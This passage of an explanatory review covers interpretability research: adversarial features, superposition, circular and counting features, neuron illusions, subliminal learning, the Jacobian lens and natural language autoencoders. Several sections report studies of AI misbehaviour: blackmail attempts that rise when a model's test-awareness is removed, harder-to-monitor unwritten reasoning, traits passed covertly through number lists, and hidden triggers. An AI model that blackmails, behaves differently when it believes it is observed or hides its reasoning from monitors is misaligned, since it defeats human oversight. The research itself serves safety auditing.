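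In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures without using shared features. Each alteration had to fool a particular network while ten others, trained separately on the same pictures, still gave the right answer. The alterations fooled their target about 99% of the time and a newly trained network less than 2% of the time. A classifier trained on the altered pictures got less than 3% of normal pictures right, compared with 24–33% for one trained on pictures with standard alterations. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist, not that these features cause every adversarial example. Both results can be true, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

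In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how widely useful these features are. They used several methods to train networks on pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then measured the accuracy of linear probes on each network's activations, as a share of the accuracy after training on normal pictures.

| Training method (Tiny ImageNet pictures) | Robust features | Non-robust features |
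|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Restoring noisy pictures | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Matching two versions of the same picture | 0.78 | 0.07 |

They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. However, they had extracted these features from networks trained to predict labels, so the pictures contained whatever that kind of training picks up. The table shows that other kinds of learner make little use of these patterns, but it does not show that the patterns are absent from normal pictures, where the classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues had used them successfully.

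Superposition is another possible explanation for why the alterations look like noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that an attack changes many features at once, and that the only thing these features have in common is their overlap with the target. If so, an alteration has no single meaning to name, even if each feature it changes has one. They present strong evidence that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples, and consider it a possible main cause.

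Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected the two accounts in a toy network that represents 100 features with only 20 numbers. Thirty features were strong, and the other 70 were weak, standing in for non-robust features. Training on altered inputs made the network drop exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. But the weak features were 30 times weaker by design, and a small alteration does the most damage to a weak signal. The experiment therefore shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that real image networks sort their features this way.

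### Missing words

People may also perceive everything a concept depends on and still have no word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this will happen often enough to require new words. They start from the premise that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and that even the concepts they seem to share probably differ on close inspection. Their example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and nobody has yet identified the general concept behind it.

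Hewitt and colleagues also treat understanding a machine as a problem of communication, in which people need to refer to its concepts and combine them in sentences. Words suit this purpose because they leave out most detail but still convey something useful. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little. If machine concepts are new, and people need to discuss them at a useful level of detail, new words are the natural tool. They also trained a few such words into a language model.

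Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description may be able to replace a missing word for any concept. They object that this would be impractical, like describing a house every time one wanted to mention it, and that people could no longer form combinations such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". The "can't" in their title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary", is therefore stronger than their argument, which is mainly about practicality.

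Descriptions can become very long when unnamed concepts build on one another. Suppose that describing a concept takes ten words, two of which each refer to the same simpler concept, which also takes ten words to describe, and so on down to a concept that ordinary words can describe. Without names, the full description has to include the simpler description twice at every level. It has 28 words with two levels, 64 with three and 9,208 with ten, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind, even though every word is familiar. If each concept has a name, ten definitions of ten words are enough.

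Long descriptions have become easier to produce since the argument appeared. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to investigate Claude's Russian answers also rebuild each activation from its written description alone. The more accurately they do this, the more it supports the reply, but the descriptions can still be long and hard to combine.

Hewitt and colleagues disagree with another reply, that machine concepts will come to match human ones as models improve. They expect the opposite, because adversarial examples will probably persist and machines that surpass people will do things people do not yet know how to do. But a machine can surpass people without new concepts. A Go program can also win by examining more continuations with concepts that experts already have, so a surprising move is weak evidence for an unknown concept. To support the claim that the program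 has one, a researcher has to look inside the network and check whether something other than known concepts drives the choice of move.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a new word does not provide understanding. Calling a state "blick" lets people refer to it, but they still have to learn when it occurs and what it does.

### Days on a circle

Some concepts seem nameless because researchers examine them one direction at a time. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week in order, evenly around a circle, with Monday at the right-hand end of the horizontal axis. Tuesday and Sunday then share a horizontal position, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. A researcher who looked only at the horizontal axis would find these pairs, which match no familiar concept, and could miss the weekly cycle.

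| Day | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The two directions together represent the day of the week. A researcher who looked only at the horizontal direction would find a feature that has similar values for Tuesday and Sunday, and for Thursday and Friday, a grouping that no language has a word for.

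*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines features that need more than one dimension. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that never occur together. The circle of days does not split either way. A day's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values, so the two are not independent, and both are nonzero for most days, so they do occur together.

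Engels and colleagues looked for such features by training sparse autoencoders, grouping dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, and examining each group as a whole. They found circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The researchers also reported that the circle of days represented time continuously, with the early hours of a day closer to the previous day and the late hours closer to the next.

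Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim challenged this last claim in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026). A researcher with only seven average activations, one for each day, interpolates the curve between them, so the model may never use the points in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the activation for a day along the circle at a constant speed, starting from an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. They also measured how much a tiny change to the activation affected a later layer. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, as expected for activations the model normally produces. The areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

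They then searched for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the circle. Adding a clock time, as in "It was 9 pm on Monday", moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When the model had to predict the hour at which a train leaves, moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect. Moving it along the part of the difference between "early" and "late" that lies off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Neither uncertainty between two days nor thousands of excerpts from ordinary web text filled the gaps.

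The challenge is compatible with the circular order of the days, but it shows that this model mainly uses seven states, each with an ordinary name, and that the unnamed points between them probably represent nothing. The result depends on the layer, because moving the activation at a layer near the output produced smoother changes. It also covers only the days of the week, and other curves may be continuous.

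### Counting characters

A better example of a useful curve comes from a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line. In text with a fixed line width, a new line starts when the next word does not fit. An 80-character line that already has 74 characters has room for a space and "night", but not for a space and "evening". Claude receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the character count from the lengths of the tokens.

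*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model represents this count as a position along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. On a straight line, very similar counts would sit almost on top of each other unless the line was very long, while giving every count its own direction would take far more dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a plausible compromise.

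Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model decides to break a line. The model adds up the lengths of tokens to find its position on the curve. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, then twist the curve to estimate how much of the line remains. Finally, the model arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a linear boundary can separate cases where it should break the line from those where it should not. Interventions on the activations supported this account. The researchers also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, much as an optical illusion disrupts a person's judgement of length.

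A sparse autoencoder divides this curve into many features, each active over a certain range of counts. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular place. Someone reading the passages that activate one of these features would find recipes, news and poems with no common topic, because the shared property is distance from the start of the line. The feature is simple to describe once somebody thinks to measure that distance. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a search for the same mechanism in open models, reports that automatic labels often fail to describe what such features do.

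*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* adds evidence that models use the curve to make predictions. In a small transformer trained to predict line breaks, the curve formed around the time its predictions became accurate. Ablating the curve had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve took shape.

### One neuron, several meanings

Sometimes people give a neuron a name that doesn't fit it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the language model BERT with a common method. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for something these sentences shared. A neuron that seemed to represent a clear, simple concept in one collection of text seemed to represent a different, equally clear concept in another. They found the same illusion with directions that combine several neurons.

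Suppose, for example, that a neuron's output is the sum of two scores, one for dates and one for songs. In a collection of history articles with hardly any songs, the ten sentences that activate it most strongly will all contain dates. In a collection of music reviews with hardly any dates, they will all mention songs. A researcher who studies only one collection will find a perfect pattern and miss half of what the neuron does. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this illusion partly to common text collections, each of which covers only a small part of possible English sentences, and partly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. They recommended testing any interpretation on several collections.

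Patterns can also arise by chance when researchers examine many neurons. Suppose a tenth of all sentences have some property, such as mentioning food. The probability that at least seven of ten random sentences have it is about nine in a million. But with 10,000 neurons and 1,000 properties a reader would find meaningful, there are ten million combinations, and about 90 of them would show such a pattern even if the neurons responded at random.

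Familiar names make these mistakes harder to notice. Hewitt and colleagues mention the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose output rose and fell with how positive a text was. They would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. The new label does not correct an illusion by itself, because if the neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture, the label only names that mixture.

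### Codes between machines

Machines can also develop signals for one another without starting from a human vocabulary. In a *referential game*, one agent sees an object and sends symbols to a second agent, which must work out something about the object. Both receive a reward if the second agent is right. Kottur and colleagues studied such a game in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). Each object had one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles, giving 64 combinations.

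A *compositional* code would have a symbol for each property, so 12 symbols could describe all 64 objects, including combinations absent from training. The agents did not need such a code to earn their reward. When they had enough symbols, the answering agent, which saw the object, used a different symbol for each combination. This worked in training but was of little use for new combinations. A largely compositional code appeared only when the researchers both restricted the vocabulary and stopped the answering agent from remembering earlier rounds.

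People could still use a list of 64 entries to translate a code with one symbol per object. The numbers in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) are much harder to translate. Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, although the lists did not mention animals. Harmful traits could pass between models in a similar way. The effect generally disappeared if the teacher and the student came from different original models.

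Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that both models start with the same weights, and that a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. Let J be the matrix that translates small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs for the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

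η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The dot product of this change with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts with different weights, its own J no longer matches the teacher's, and the guarantee is lost.

The trait in this case has an ordinary name, but the signal in the numbers does not. That signal consists of tiny biases toward some numbers over others, and it affects only a network with nearly the same weights. The trait would be hard to find by examining the lists alone, but asking the student about its favourite animal would reveal it immediately.

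### Illegible and unverbalised reasoning

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, producing a text called a *chain of thought*. If training rewards only the final answer, the text has to help the model even if a reader can't make sense of it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model trained mainly in this way, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. An extra reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. This suggests that such training puts some pressure on models to write less readably, although a mix of English and Chinese is still far from a private code.

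In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on immediate safety problems. One reason is that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting activations directly have become more urgent.

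A model's unwritten reasoning may still use concepts that people know. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a safety test in which Claude has an opportunity to commit blackmail. In some cases where Claude declined and did not mention any suspicion, the descriptions of its activations still included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", a thought anyone can understand. Such descriptions cannot prove that the model's own concept matches the words, because they can contain false details and the tool would describe any state in English. But the absence of a concept from a model's written output is not evidence that the concept has no human name. The model may have left it out because nothing in its training rewarded writing it down.

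### Foreign or merely undescribed

One good description is enough to show that a concept was merely undescribed, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it is foreign to people. The network that multiplies modulo a prime seemed to use a clutter of frequencies until researchers ordered the numbers differently. Researchers can still make the foreign explanation more or less likely by ruling out the alternatives:

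1. They can check that there is a concept to describe, by testing the feature on several collections and giving the same readers random directions for comparison.
2. They can examine related directions together. A grouping of Tuesday with Sunday then turns out to be part of a circle of days.
3. They can test whether other networks use the same feature. Nakkiran's alterations failed this test, so they reflect quirks of one network. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues passed it for networks trained on labels, but did much worse with other training methods.
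4. They can ask someone who has only a description to predict the feature's activation on new inputs. If predictions keep improving as the description gets longer, the main thing missing is a short word. If they level off far below what another network achieves on the same inputs, the description is missing something that the network detects.
5. They can let people practise on examples and tell them after each answer whether it was right. People who learn to recognise the feature without being able to explain it have the concept but not the words, as many people do with a friend's voice.

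If people still do no better than chance after long practice while new networks succeed, the concept is foreign to unaided human perception. Non-robust features are the strongest candidates among the cases here, because classifiers learned them from pictures in which people see only the wrong animal. Such a concept can still have an exact description. In the invented example of cats and dogs, subtracting the average of 10,000 dog pictures from the average of 10,000 cat pictures would reveal the hidden pattern clearly enough for someone to draw it and name it. That person would still need a computer to tell whether any single picture contained it.

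## Translating internal states into words

People usually name a feature by collecting inputs that activate it and working out what they have in common. Two methods that Anthropic researchers published in 2026 translate a language model's activations into English more directly. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, and natural language autoencoders generate short descriptions of the activation. Both methods produce words for any activation, so the hard part is checking whether the translation is good.

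### The Jacobian lens

A language model scores every token by multiplying the last layer's vector by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix W. An activation from a middle layer still has to pass through the remaining layers, so multiplying it by W directly often gives nonsense. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) estimates what the remaining layers do to an activation on average.

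A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case it records how much each number in a final-layer vector changes when each number in a middle-layer activation changes very slightly. A change at token position t can affect the output at t and at every later position t′. The lens for layer ℓ uses

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The readout for an activation h is

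softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Researchers then read the tokens at the top of the list. The lens also gives each token its own direction at each layer, which they can use for steering and ablation.

Averaging across contexts separates what a direction represents from what the model does with it in any one context. Suppose a small step along some direction changes the scores of three words as follows.

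| Context | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an animal | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting its legs | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Describing a barn | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Average | +3 | +2 | +1 |

Someone who looked only at the second context would call this direction "eight", but on average it does most for "spider".

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and works well only in later layers. Another, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's next token from each layer, so it tends to miss the model's intermediate steps. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens listed "red" almost from the start.

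### Swapping a spider for an ant

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout at middle layers. To test whether the model was using it, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. For example, an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The swap left everything at right angles to the directions for those two words unchanged. The model then answered 6.

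They repeated this swap with 50 questions that each involve one unspoken step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use *spider* before it has worked out *eight*. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some "eight".

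A model can also use a single direction to answer several kinds of questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts, especially number words, that were already weak in the readout before the swap.

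About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in activations. The researchers call the set of activations that one can build from a few such directions the *J-space*. To test whether it has a special role, they built a separate representation of each unspoken concept by averaging activations from prompts that imply it. They then split each average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the model's answer in 61% of 90 questions, although that part usually contained only 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed, which shows that even the remainder worked mostly through the J-space.

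### Fluent text without the J-space

The model can do many tasks without these directions. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations while it read a Spanish passage. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage.

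They also removed the ten strongest directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently, and it judged sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a text about as well as before. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep in its activations.

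Summaries, translations, sonnets and answers to trivia questions also became much worse, falling well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the affected tasks do not separate neatly from the unaffected ones as reasoning versus speech. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the context requires, and can do without it for "automatic" tasks. But they cannot predict which tasks are automatic, and they propose independence from the J-space as a possible definition, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space.

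The "global workspace" in the paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for report and deliberate thought when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. The researchers see a functional similarity in language models but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

### Early layers and longer phrases

In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read what they do contain. Even in later layers, the top tokens sometimes make no sense to people. The lens also lists concepts without their relations, so "Alice", "Bob" and "lent" could appear in the readout no matter who lent something to whom.

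Some extensions try to produce cleaner readouts. The R-lens changes how the Jacobians are calculated. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly drop the clusters with poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

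Each direction also corresponds to only one token, so the concept of a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two entries, "prompt" and "injection". Anthropic's extensions, the Template Lens and the Oracle Lens, can handle phrases, but the Template Lens requires a list of concepts in advance and the Oracle Lens requires additional trained models.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, present a method with less preparation, called Concept Lens. It works in two steps:

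1. It takes tokens from the readout, such as "black", and has the model complete them into candidate phrases that suit the prompt, such as "black hole".
2. It inserts each candidate into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept. From the activations a few words later, it builds a direction for the whole phrase and compares this with the original activation.

They tested it on five open models with 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. On average, the right phrase was among the top ten entries for 36.6% of prompts when the method started from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the Template Lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, it was in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. The method is therefore much better at ranking the right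 phrase highly than at generating it.

### Asking questions about an activation

A reader given a list of phrases still has to work out how they fit together. Earlier researchers had trained language models to answer questions about activations, using full sentences. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, takes its training activations from conversations with a known property, such as a user's request that the assistant bring quantum mechanics into its next reply. The model receives an activation and a question about the conversation, and learns to give the known answer. Karvonen and colleagues later added other training tasks, such as reproducing the text around an activation, and called the resulting models *activation oracles*.

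These methods can train only on activations for which someone already knows a correct answer, so their usefulness elsewhere depends on how well they generalise. The question can also reveal the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewording shifted their test scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, given an activation from an answer about bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up story about a memorable brand name. People also have to know what to ask, and nobody investigating Claude's Russian answers had reason to ask whether the model thought an English-speaking user was really Russian.

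### Two models that pass notes

A *natural language autoencoder* needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It consists of two models, both adapted from the one under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in place of a token's vector and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair to minimise

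L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. They report the result as the share of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

with h̄ for the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

If both models start as plain copies, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would need to keep track of at each point. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn them back into activations. After this step alone, the reconstructions explain about 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the activations.

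The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses discrete words, which don't change gradually when its weights change slightly. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation h, and each description z gets a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖². If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first less likely and the third more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. By the end of training, the autoencoders explained 0.6–0.8 of the variance in the activations.

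The loss does not require readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing a description would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

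Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Adding this vector to the activation at the line break steered the model to the new rhyme about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" roughly equally common. Other completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

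The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and odd answers were more common with the resulting vector than with a random one. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses, because the edit does not mention a number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in Anthropic's public service.

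### More accurate and less truthful

Descriptions from these autoencoders also contain *confabulations*, claims that the source text does not support. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such claims are in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A separate language model split each description into single claims and compared them with the text that produced the activation. It labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and had to quote evidence for the first two labels. Between 76.3% and 92.6% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported.

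The descriptions were still informative. A description of a biography can have every name wrong and still make it clear that the text is a biography. Another judge, which saw only the description, answered questions about the text's topic, tense, language and other properties with 79–86% accuracy. It also picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Lek and colleagues then trained their own autoencoders for three models. As reconstruction improved, so did a stricter measure of usefulness, which compares each description with one of a similar text that has a different answer. For example, knowing only that someone lent a book doesn't help distinguish "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book". Meanwhile, the descriptions became less reliable and less well written. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects correlated with the variance explained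 at between 0.78 and 0.96.

By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training. They studied different models and used a different test, so both findings could be correct. The correlations are between quantities that change together over a training run, so they cannot show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

The 76–93% figure counts claims that the text doesn't support, and some of these may still be true of the model. For example, a correct statement that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" could count as unsupported because the word was not yet in the text. But wrong names and invented quotations are errors, and they make it harder to trust claims that nobody can check against the text.

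### Four directions

Lek and colleagues also describe information that the training reward ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors of length 1, pointing right, left, up or down. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of them, so it is informative. But the average of right and left is zero, just like the average of all four. If H is the activation and u the reconstructor's guess, both of length 1, the average error is

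average of ‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2(μ · u)

where μ is the average of the remaining possibilities. With μ = 0, the error is 2 for every guess, so the verbalizer earns nothing for "horizontal".

An alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose the true vector is "right", (1, 0). The procedure multiplies it by 0.71 and adds random noise of the same scale, which gives (0.5, 0.5). This point is equally close to "right" and "up", (0, 1).

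| What the reconstructor knows | Best estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy only | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.58 |
| Noisy copy and "horizontal" | (0.61, 0) | 0.15 |

The description now lowers the error, so it receives a reward. Flow-NLA sums the errors over many noise levels, because a nearly clean copy reveals the answer and a nearly random one doesn't help.

The new reward reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims in all three models.

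| Model under study | Anthropic's release | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Accuracy on questions about the text stayed within about one percentage point of the standard method's. Still, well over half of the claims lacked support. The four-direction example explains why the standard reward misses some true information, but not why it encourages false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may also reward unsupported wording, since it never compares a description with the source text. They also caution that the training runs differed in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the results to the new reward alone.

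### Picking out a state or explaining it

A description could be accurate about the text and still be wrong about the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a state that becomes active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right activation. If the second part were replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed vector. Good reconstruction therefore shows that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, but not that it correctly characterises what the activation does.

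Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat reconstruction as proof either. They recommend reading descriptions for general themes, which are right more often than names and quotations, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They also found that deleting true claims usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that all of these claims were about the text. Deleting false claims related to the text's topic also did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the topic more than truth.

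The main safeguard is to check important claims by other methods. In one case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate trace supported this, since the model's features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while it read the problem.

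Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are unavailable where people need them most. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that descriptions mention testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the prompts are more realistic. But a state that only registers artificial-looking text would change in the same way.

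An experiment with the Jacobian lens partly answers this objection. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could attempt blackmail, and removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words. The model then said that the scenario was a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 to 13. Recognising the situation as artificial therefore seems to have been one of the things that kept the model from attempting blackmail. The experiment cannot distinguish "this is a test" from "this is fiction", but it does test a claim about a state's effect on behaviour without direct access to the model's beliefs.

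Šekrst and Geld propose checking descriptions in a similar way. A researcher would edit only the part that says what a state does, as with "reward" and "penalty", and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, the score provides no support for that part. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and compare its behaviour with what the edited description predicts. Šekrst and Geld also propose printing the two parts of a description separately and marking untested claims as hypotheses. This seems a sensible standard for safety audits, and it takes far less work than tracing the whole computation behind each answer.

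### Concepts without words

The Jacobian lens can express a state only through words the model already has. A concept with no single word for it might appear as several loosely related tokens, or not at all. The method also partly produced the finding that models reason through verbalizable representations, because the researchers started by looking for directions linked to words. They accept that a model's workspace may contain more than these directions, and they predict that language models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

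A concept can have a name even if the readout does not show one. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude continue a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The model had used an ordinary concept in a form the lens could not read, and put it into words only when a question required it. Before calling a state nameless, researchers can therefore try giving the model tasks that require it to report the information.

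A natural language autoencoder can use more than single words, but its text may identify an unfamiliar concept without conveying it. Suppose a model has a single concept that covers certain apologies, tide tables and chess endings. The description might list those three things, and the reconstructor might recover the activation perfectly. But the reconstructor started as a copy of the same model, so it may already have the concept and need only a hint. A person reading the same list would not know what else the concept covers, and so would fail the earlier test of predicting the activation on new inputs from a description alone.

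The autoencoders also leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and some of that may be information that the model cannot put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model may be unable to describe hidden triggers its trainers have built into it, even though other methods can detect them. But the gap could also come from imperfect training or from the limit of about 500 tokens per description. Researchers could replace an activation with its reconstruction and see which tasks the model then fails. If it still failed one of them after the autoencoder had been trained further and allowed much longer descriptions, the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction would be a good place to look for a concept the model cannot describe.

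## Teaching people concepts that machines have found

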